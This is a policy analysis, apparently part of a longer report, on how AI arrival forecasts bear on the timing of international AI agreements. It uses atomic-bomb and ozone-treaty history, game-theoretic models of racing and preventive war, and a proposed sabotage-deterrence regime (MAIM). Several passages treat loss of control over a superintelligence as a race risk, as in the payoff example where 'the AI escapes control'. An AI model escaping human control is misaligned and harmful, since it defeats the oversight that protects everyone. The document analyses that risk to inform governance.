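| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 96%, 90% | 93%, 87% | 87%, 81% |

These figures are approximate because the forecasters gave probabilities for only a few dates, and the rows spread the probability evenly between those dates. For the November forecast, the calculation also assumes that the chance of arrival after 2027 is spread over later years as it was in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. That assumption probably makes an agreement look more likely to be ready in time than it is, since the evidence that made arrival by 2027 more likely probably did the same for arrival by 2029.

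With a four-year lead time, an early start raises the chance of having an agreement ready in time by 24 percentage points on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the largest gain. The gain is 16 points on Ord's forecast and only 6 on the panel's, because the panel thinks talks begun in 2031 would very probably be early enough. The gain is also smaller on the November forecast, between 10 and 19 points, because there is a large chance that AI would arrive before either negotiation finished.

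The November forecast is therefore a weaker argument for opening a four-year negotiation than the milder forecast it replaced, but a much stronger one for agreements that take months. If the probability of arrival before 2028 is spread evenly from the forecast's publication to the end of 2027, an agreement that takes six months from January 2027 would have a roughly 63–80% chance of being ready in time.

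Which forecast gives the stronger reason to hurry also depends on how long an agreement takes. If it takes two years, starting in 2027 adds 35 percentage points to the chance of being ready in time on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, and 18 on Ord's. If it takes eight years, the gain is only about 9 points on Kokotajlo's forecast but 14 on Ord's. A ministry that wants a slow, ambitious treaty should therefore base its case for starting now on the substantial chance that AI will arrive in the late 2030s.

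Uncertainty about how long talks would take has little effect on the chance that they finish in time. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they take two years, a 50% chance that they take four and a 25% chance that they take eight. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, talks that begin in January 2027 would then have a 53% chance of finishing in time, compared with 55% if they were certain to take four years. Guest's doubt about whether the talks would happen has a much larger effect. If there is only a 40% chance that governments negotiate seriously, the chance of an agreement in time falls from 55% to about 22%.

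Repeating the calculation later can make delay look harmless, because the later calculation leaves out the futures in which AI arrived while governments were waiting. In January 2031, if AI had not yet arrived, a minister using Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast would give a new four-year negotiation a 56% chance (30.5 ÷ 54.5) of finishing in time. That is no worse than the chance in 2027, so the minister might wrongly conclude that nothing had been lost.

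The choice of deadline affects all of these results. Under the slow forecast, an agreement that took effect after AI reached the milestone could still be useful for decades, because most of the changes it governed would not have happened yet. Under the fast forecast, the deadline might come earlier. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. After such a theft, a limit on American companies alone would achieve much less.

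Under Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, an extra year raises the chance that an agreement is ready in time by about 9 points, whether the year comes from faster negotiation or slower AI development. For example, a four-year negotiation that began in January 2027 would have a 55% chance of being ready in time, or 63% if companies or governments delayed AI's arrival by a year.

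## When is it better to wait before negotiating?

Starting early makes an agreement more likely to be ready in time, but it can also make the agreement worse. Governments that negotiate before they understand a technology may limit the wrong thing and then find the limit hard to change. Waiting is better if they will soon learn enough to agree on much better terms and the delay does little harm.

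### What governments gain by waiting

A rule made early can fail to cover some of the ways AI improves. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Within a year, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by computing for longer on each question, and a training threshold does not count that computing. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects AI to keep improving even under an international cap on training, because companies could still find better algorithms and data. The cap might usefully slow progress, but governments could not rely on it to stop progress.

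Bad terms can also last. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967. Its members have never changed that list, although India, Pakistan and North Korea have since tested weapons. An AI treaty that gave special rights to the countries leading in AI in 2027 might be just as hard to change. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly explain how a single dissatisfied country can leave.

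Finke therefore proposes that governments agree to a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax them. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Withdrawing would let them respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. But companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the fixed period preparing to race.

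Negotiations also use up political support and leaders' time. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and a leader who spends a summit on AI has less time for trade or Taiwan. If talks fail, the next leader may not want to try again.

After a visible accident, governments may agree to things they had resisted for years. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government took two days to admit it. By the end of September, countries had adopted a convention that required them to notify each other of such accidents, and it took effect in October. Diplomats moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines the year before. Chernobyl is therefore a reason to wait before pressing for signatures, but not before drafting the text. Waiting also makes sense only if the accident is bad enough to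 alarm governments but not so bad that an agreement no longer helps.

A false alarm makes the next warning less credible. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped when some of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. A foreign ministry that persuaded its allies to negotiate by wrongly predicting superintelligence in 2027 would have trouble persuading them with a similar warning in 2029. Officials can reduce this danger by presenting the forecast as a probability from the start.

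Later negotiators may also have better tools. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two governments could each send an AI delegate that knew its country's secrets. The delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes sense to leave some problems, such as nanotechnology, mostly until AI can help. But they warn that new treaties and institutions could still take years, because superintelligence might not speed up the negotiations much.

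### What governments lose by waiting

Some harms are permanent. If a company publishes a dangerous model, or a spy copies it, governments can't get every copy back through a later agreement. They could still agree on better security for the next model, but the first might already be enough for an attacker.

Some opportunities also disappear if governments wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the United States and China could promise now that whichever of them reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one country had won, it would no longer have this reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that the last major treaty on outer space has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules that governments make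 now for autonomous weapons could shape much later decisions. This favors acting early only if the rules are good, since bad rules could last just as long.

The hardest problem with waiting is that good evidence may come too late to use. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily change a new technology, but they can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. He recommended choosing policies that would be easy to correct, since nobody was likely to get them right the first time.

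The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a similar problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve suddenly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to consider a risk before they have much evidence about it. Measures taken early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, the risk may arrive before they are ready.

Acting late is hard for a different reason in each dilemma. Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched as people came to depend on it, which is a serious concern under the slow forecast. The evidence dilemma is worse under the fast forecast, because clear evidence of a danger may appear only a few months before the danger itself. A government may not even see that evidence if some of it comes from unreleased models, as it does at Anthropic.

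### What an open choice is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a paper about whether to develop a natural area. Once developers have built on it, nobody can restore it. If the government waits, it may learn how much people value the wilderness, and it can still allow building later. Arrow and Fisher showed that a government that ignores this benefit of waiting will allow too much building, even if it estimates today's costs and benefits correctly. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Economists call the benefit of waiting to learn more "option value".

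With AI, option value can favour either negotiating now or waiting, because both an agreement and the lack of one can be hard to reverse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement has drawbacks equal to 10 units of harm, whenever governments make it. If they make it now, it averts 50 units of harm in a fast world, where superintelligence arrives within years, but only 5 in a slow world, where its terms prove badly suited to the technology. If they wait until they know which world they are in, the agreement averts 10 units in the fast world, because it comes late, and 15 in the slow world, because they can design it better.

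| | Net benefit in a fast world | Net benefit in a slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement now | 50 − 10 = 40 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Agreement later | 10 − 10 = 0 | 15 − 10 = 5 |

Waiting loses 40 in the fast world and gains 10 in the slow one. If p is the probability of the fast world, acting now is better when

40p > 10(1 − p),

which means when p is above 20%. More generally, if waiting loses L in the fast world and gains G in the slow one, acting now is better when p is above G ÷ (G + L).

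Suppose p is 15%. An agreement now would have an average net benefit of 1.75, while waiting would have one of 4.25. A minister who only checked whether the agreement's average net benefit was positive would sign it, which is the mistake Arrow and Fisher warned about. That net benefit is positive whenever p is above about 11%, but waiting is still better when p is between 11% and 20%.

The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions. The table below changes the original example in several ways.

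| Change to the example | Chance of a fast world above which acting now is better |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A late agreement still averts 30 in the fast world | 33% |
| Governments can sign now and, in the slow world, pay 3 more to correct the terms, so that the agreement averts 15 | 7% |
| There is only a 50% chance of learning in time which world it is, and without that knowledge a late agreement isn't worth making | 16% |
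| Talks now have a 50% chance of failing, cost 10 either way, and can't be repeated | 45% |
| Talks now and talks later both have a 50% chance of failing, on the same terms | 33% |

These numbers are invented, so no ministry should adopt any of the thresholds. But the example shows that advisers can agree on the probability of a fast world and still disagree about whether to wait. Even a small chance of a fast world justifies signing early if the agreement is easy to correct, but the chance has to be much larger if early talks will probably fail and use up political support.

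The last two rows describe a dispute inside the US government in 1945. Officials who wanted to delay talks on the atomic bomb doubted that the Soviet Union would accept or honour an agreement. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, came to think that delay would make the Soviet Union even less likely to agree.

### When would the Soviet Union get the bomb?

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the atomic bomb secret and rejected announcing it as a step towards international control. Vannevar Bush, the head of US wartime research, was alarmed and wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt "had thought the matter only part way through".

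Five days later, Bush and James Conant, another senior science official, sent Stimson a memorandum of their own. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, they expected that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and hoped to prevent an arms race by sharing scientific information through an international organisation. Its inspectors would have free access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) reports that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg think Bush and Conant wanted to convince officials that the United States and Britain could not keep their monopoly. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt.

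General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build its own bomb, so he expected the United States to have a long military and diplomatic advantage. Industrialists who advised the government in 1945 estimated the American lead in production at three to ten years, according to the Department of Energy.

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found that Groves made three different forecasts in the autumn of 1945. In September, Groves said the Soviet Union might need seven to ten years to build an atomic bomb at a normal peacetime pace. In October, he said another great power would take five to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 if it worked in complete secrecy. Time's *World War III Preview* reported the last forecast as 20 to 60 years, alongside a forecast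 of three years from Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate who had recently visited the Soviet Union.

Groves knew that building a bomb need not take so long. In the same hearings, he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that he could do it again from nothing in about two years if he had full authority and nobody interfered. His long forecast came from his low opinion of Soviet engineers and the war-ruined Soviet economy. He also knew a secret, unknown to most other forecasters, that his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

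Stimson had at first favoured waiting. In May 1945, he compared America's position to a "royal straight flush". In July, he advised Truman to "go slowly" in sharing anything with the Soviet Union, and to look for ways to use the bomb to make that country freer. By September, he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that demanding political change first would cause enough resentment to make the change less likely.

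He also thought that whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty to build a bomb mattered much less than whether it would be a willing partner when it succeeded. He argued that if the United States kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious and work harder to build their own. He admitted that an early approach was a gamble on their good faith and might help them build a bomb slightly sooner, but he thought waiting was more dangerous.

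Stimson wanted the United States to consult Britain and then approach Moscow directly, offering to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States would also lock away its existing bombs if all three countries promised never to use one without the others' consent. He expected an open debate among many countries to achieve nothing.

The Cabinet spent most of its 21 September meeting discussing whether to share atomic secrets, although this was not the core of Stimson's plan. The Department of Energy cites polls from that month in which about 70% of the public, and more than 90% of the members of Congress who answered, opposed sharing them. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson, but Truman never committed himself to the plan.

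James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, hoped that the monopoly would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. He tried to use it to that end at a conference in London that autumn and failed. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes came home with little interest in talks on controlling the bomb and told colleagues he would urge Truman to procrastinate. In November, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission instead, which let Byrnes avoid dealing directly with Moscow.

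The American negotiating position grew out of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which government advisers completed in March 1946. It listed what the United States would risk by giving up its monopoly, including its stockpile, its factories and its experience of making bombs. In June, Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the UN. Under it, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

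The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the weapons first and controls later. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent. By 1948, the commission had reported that it was deadlocked.

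The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly five years after Bush and Conant's memorandum and just under four years after Stimson's. The test surprised almost everyone in Washington. In September 1948, the CIA had given mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the probable one. Gordin points out that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so the date they expected kept getting later. Many never specified whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach the United States.

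The government put great effort into these forecasts, but the explosion itself settled the argument. Gordin thinks the forecasters had an easier task than people who predict AGI today, because they were watching one country build something the United States had already built. They still failed to allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice civilian needs and use terror to speed up the work. A government that plans to negotiate once experts agree that AGI is near could therefore wait too long.

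It is less clear that the United States lost an agreement by waiting. State Department minutes from 1945 record Byrnes's doubts about inspection. American representatives could barely move around Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected the Soviet Union to be worse. He had pressed Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, until Oppenheimer admitted the prospects were "pretty bad". Another paper in the State Department records recommended that the military chiefs accept that no realistic inspection system was yet in sight.

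Historians share some of these doubts. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway doubted that a different American approach would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb. Stalin had ordered a full-scale programme in August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote to Truman, and Soviet spies had already sent him details of the American work. An American approach to Stalin in 1944 would have come before that order, but it would have revealed the project during the war, and he might still have refused inspectors.

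Groves's badly mistaken forecast suggested that the United States would lose little by waiting. But even a correct forecast would not have produced an agreement if Stalin would have refused any acceptable offer. The stronger lesson is that the United States gained so little from the delay. Its nuclear monopoly did not win it better terms in London or at the UN, and the inspection problem was no closer to a solution when the monopoly ended.

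### The ozone talks

Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer before scientists understood the danger. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The danger later seemed to shrink. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

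This was a reasonable argument for waiting, and governments partly followed it. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, but the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. In March 1985, about twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs. They also agreed to keep working towards limits.

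Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by around 40%, which no model had predicted. Some scientists blamed CFCs, while others suspected changes in air currents or solar activity. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators deliberately left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. It probably still influenced the governments that sent them.

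On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica to find out what was destroying the ozone. Their measurements soon provided strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible.

The Montreal Protocol's 1987 limits were too weak to stop chlorine from rising in the upper atmosphere. But the protocol required regular scientific reviews, and a large majority of its members could tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990, members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and two years later richer countries brought the date forward to 1996. This resembles the case in the earlier example where governments can easily correct an early agreement.

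One mistake took much longer to fix. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and countries did not agree to reduce them until 2016. This problem would still have been a poor reason to delay the Montreal Protocol, because CFCs also warm the climate and waiting would have left more of them in the air.

The comparison with AI has limits. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Scientists in any country could measure the ozone layer, and no government could gain a military advantage by secretly making more refrigerants. AI is more like the atomic bomb in these respects.

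Ozone negotiators also had time to correct their first attempt. The protocol's first review was due in 1990, three years after countries signed it. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 500-fold in three years.

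## How do expected timelines change what rivals will agree to?

A government that expects superintelligence soon has more to gain by building it first, which makes it less willing to accept limits on AI. But it also has more reason to fear that a hurried race will end with nobody in control, and that fear makes it more willing to accept them. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how sudden it expects the change to be and whether it thinks it is ahead.

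### The prize and the shared danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in June 2024. He thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety during the intelligence explosion, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

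Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the United States could lose such a race, provoke a war, or help build an AI that nobody can control. War could start through a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or because a state that was falling behind let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that China would not attack before the United States won and that Washington would use its lead for safety. If China were only a few months behind, Washington would also have little time for safety work.

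No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so enemies should be able to agree on preventing this. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind, and compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

An example with invented numbers shows how large the danger might have to be before mutual restraint is better than racing alone. Suppose two countries get 50 each if neither races. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10, unless the AI escapes control and both get nothing. Racing alone is better until the chance of disaster reaches about 44%. If leaders think disaster is much worse than losing, and value it at −100, the threshold falls to 21%. If disaster is worth zero but racing alone wins only 60 instead of 90,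 as someone who expects AI to spread slowly might think, the threshold is 17%.

Below the threshold, each country would break an agreement even if it were sure the other would keep it. Verification might be enough above the threshold, because each country would keep the agreement if it could be sure the other would too. But a country that expected its rival to race would still have reason to race as well. RAND, a US research organisation, describes the choice facing the United States and China as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage.

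Analysts disagree about how much a lead in AI would be worth. An article in Lawfare argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than past weapons did, so a lead will bring only small and temporary rewards. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an enemy with superintelligence.

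Leaders who believe that building AGI first would be decisive will race to do it, even if they are wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame an all-out race on the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

### Why sudden change makes bargaining harder

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states may still fight. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and so fail to find a deal, or they may find one but be unable to trust each other to keep it. The second is a commitment problem, which arises when a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep the deal's terms. *War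 as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately.

Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth or influence in each of 11 periods. They can fight in any period. If they fight, each side loses 10 units, and the winner takes everything from then on. At first each has a 0.5 chance of winning, but one is about to develop much better AI, which will reduce the other's chance to 0.1.

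If the whole fall comes in one step after the first period, the declining state can fight now for an expected value of

0.5 × 1,100 − 10 = 540.

If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole 100 in the first period. After that, the rising state only needs to offer as much as the declining state could win with its 0.1 chance. Peace is therefore worth at most

100 + (0.1 × 1,000 − 10) = 190.

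The declining state will fight, although both states would do better by sharing everything equally for 11 periods, which would give each 550. The rising state could sincerely promise to share equally, but from the second period it would be strong enough to break its promise and keep about nine-tenths of everything. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both states would like the promise to be believable but know it is worthless.

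Now suppose the chance falls in ten steps of 0.04. After the first period it is still 0.46, so peace can be worth as much as

100 + (0.46 × 1,000 − 10) = 550,

which is slightly better than fighting. The rising state can keep the peace by giving up 90 in the first period, 82 in the second, 74 in the third and so on. The declining state doesn't have to trust a distant promise, because in each period it receives enough to make up for the strength it is about to lose.

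| Fall in each period | Periods the fall takes | Value of fighting now | Most the declining state can expect by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 540 | 190 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 540 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 540 | 490 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 540 | 540 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 540 | 550 |

More generally, let p be the declining state's chance of winning, n the number of periods left, including the present one, and d the fall in each period. The states can keep the peace if

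d ≤ (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1).

In this example, the largest safe fall is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 0.05. If each period is a year, the states can bargain their way through a shift that takes eight years or more, but not if the same shift takes one year.

A later arrival date does not solve this problem. If the declining state's whole loss of power came after the sixth period, the states could share peacefully for five periods. But in the sixth, the declining state would expect 290 from fighting and at most 140 from waiting. A sudden change in 2045 could therefore be as dangerous as one in 2028, although governments would have many more years to prepare for it. If AI becomes powerful soon but changes the balance of power gradually, rivals should find it easier to agree.

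### Where AI may not fit the model

The model assumes that each side loses little by fighting. Those losses would have to rise from 10 to 450, or about 40% of everything at stake, before the declining state would rather accept the sudden fall than fight. Losses in a nuclear war would probably be greater than that. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking the other to stop what looked like harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

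The model also assumes that there is always 100 to divide, but AI might create far more. If peace increased the total to 450 per period after the shift, and fighting prevented this growth, the declining state would do as well by waiting as by fighting, even with only a 0.1 chance of winning later. However, its share depends on still being able to threaten to fight. If superintelligence left it with no chance of winning, the rising state could keep the whole gain.

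Both states in the model know exactly how power will shift. Real governments would have to guess, because AI ability is much harder to measure than a missile stockpile. A state might attack to prevent a shift that was never going to happen, or notice a real one too late. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that this uncertainty is central to preventive war. If a declining state could reliably detect a new weapons programme and destroy it in time, its rival would usually have no reason to start one.

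Finally, the model assumes that no promise can bind the stronger side. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. Such commitments would solve the problem directly, but only if the tools for making them were ready before the balance of power shifted.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state would try to disable a rival's AI project before the project could make the rival dominant. They propose to turn this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would know that others were watching its most advanced projects and could sabotage them, so it would avoid the most threatening kinds of research. In the example above, sabotage would make a peaceful bargain possible again if it stretched a sudden shift over eight periods or more.

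*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes how deterrence could work. The clearest red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. A state would begin with mild interference in a rival's project and escalate if the rival ignored the warning. Governments would discuss the red lines and develop ways to inspect each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is credible because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most AI companies have weak security, and chips depend on fragile supply chains.

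In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may not deter anyone. They argue that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. This reply is reasonable, but it means that MAIM might only delay a determined state.

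David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the step from automated research to superintelligence could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. Most of the forecasts in earlier sections support them, but a rival might not learn of the progress until much of that time had passed, unless its spies could steal data on unreleased models.

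In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see deterrence as a possible alternative to racing, particularly if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive victory is near. They expect deterrence to slow progress, not stop it permanently, and they worry about escalation. If companies made their systems very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a state could enforce its red lines only by threatening missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But that protection also keeps out thieves and terrorists, so governments would be reluctant to give it up.

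Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attempts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. The comparison is weak because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both could. They argue more convincingly that states will have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so agreed warnings and limits would be safer than improvised attacks.

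This argument works only if both governments take the fast forecast seriously. If Washington saw automated AI research as grounds for an attack and Beijing saw it as an ordinary way to improve software, the red line would not deter Beijing, and an attack would look to it like unprovoked aggression. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience. In the example, a state that could keep its chance of winning at 0.45 or higher after a rival's sudden advance would have no reason to fight.

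### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Uncertainty can also make agreement easier. Oran Young, who studied how countries manage shared resources, argued in 1989 that negotiators accept fairer rules when they can't tell how the rules will affect them later. He called this a "veil of uncertainty", a term he took from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. A country that might end up weaker than its rivals has reason to want rules that protect weaker countries.

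The Outer Space Treaty is a possible example. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in January 1967, when both were trying to land people on the Moon and neither could be sure of getting there first. The treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon as territory. However, they gave up little by agreeing to this, because owning part of the Moon had no obvious use.

The engineer Eric Drexler applies similar reasoning to AI in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. Governments don't know what the next systems will be able to do, how much their rivals have stolen, or whether a new method will make today's stock of chips less important. Drexler argues that no country can justifiably be confident of winning, and that this uncertainty should favour cooperation. He also warns that the danger could grow without it, because a country sure it was losing might take extreme measures.

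Suppose an agreement gives each of two countries a payoff of 50. Without it, they race. The winner gets 90 and the loser gets 10, but racing also reduces each country's payoff by 10. A country with a chance w of winning can expect 80w from the race, so it prefers the agreement if w is below 62.5%. If the countries agree about the odds, both will sign as long as the leader's chance is below that level, but if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, neither will sign.

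Such overconfidence has contributed to wars. Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't prove this to Russia without giving away its military advantage. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. A country leading in AI would have a similar problem, since the evidence that best proved its lead might also help a rival catch up.

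Governments that expect superintelligence soon can more easily guess who will build it. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in June 2026 that China was eight months behind the American frontier. That gap may decide who builds superintelligence if it arrives in 2027, but it is a poor guide to who will lead if it arrives in 2045. American officials who expect it soon therefore have less reason to accept even-handed rules, although they have more reason to want an agreement quickly. This is a reason to start talks while they are still unsure who will lead, before another advance convinces one side that it has won.

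Uncertainty helps governments sign an agreement, but it doesn't make the eventual winner keep it. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence has the same weakness as the rising state's promise in the example. Inspections and limits on training are more reliable in this respect because they take effect while neither side can yet ignore the other.

### What Washington expects

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* reports that American national security circles see the competition with China as a sprint to AGI, which one country will win within the next few years by getting there first. The paper argues that they are preparing for the wrong race, and that the contest will be a long one over which country uses AI more widely. It recommends an American strategy for spreading its use.

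In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Mallaby describes a belief, which he says is particularly strong at Anthropic, that the first company to automate its own research will be impossible to catch. He calls this belief a "delusion" because, like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects adoption to be slow.

The Trump administration's actions don't entirely fit a belief that the race will end soon. The administration talks about global dominance in AI, but it has repeatedly loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips. In August 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models had similar abilities. Mallaby says that American officials talk mainly about staying ahead of China and have almost no plan for keeping powerful AI from criminals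 and terrorists.

### Is China racing for superintelligence or for adoption?

China's published plans emphasise adoption. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI+" programme covering science, industry, public services and other fields. It set targets of more than 70% adoption for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI. At a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo that April, Xi Jinping also called for AI development to focus on applications.

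Mallaby found the same emphasis when he visited four Chinese cities in March 2026. Huawei, for instance, which designs its own chips and models, was adapting AI to particular industries, including high-speed train maintenance. He also heard more talk about safety than people in Washington sometimes assume.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, at least in public. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, who believes the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe it, but technology companies also benefit when politicians fear that regulation will help China.

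Some Chinese evidence points the other way. In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, was clearer in a Chinese interview in 2024. He said his company was aiming for AGI, which might be two, five or ten years away. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a step towards superintelligence.

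Alibaba had committed at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. Chinese companies may therefore want superintelligence without having the money or chips to pursue it as fast as American companies.

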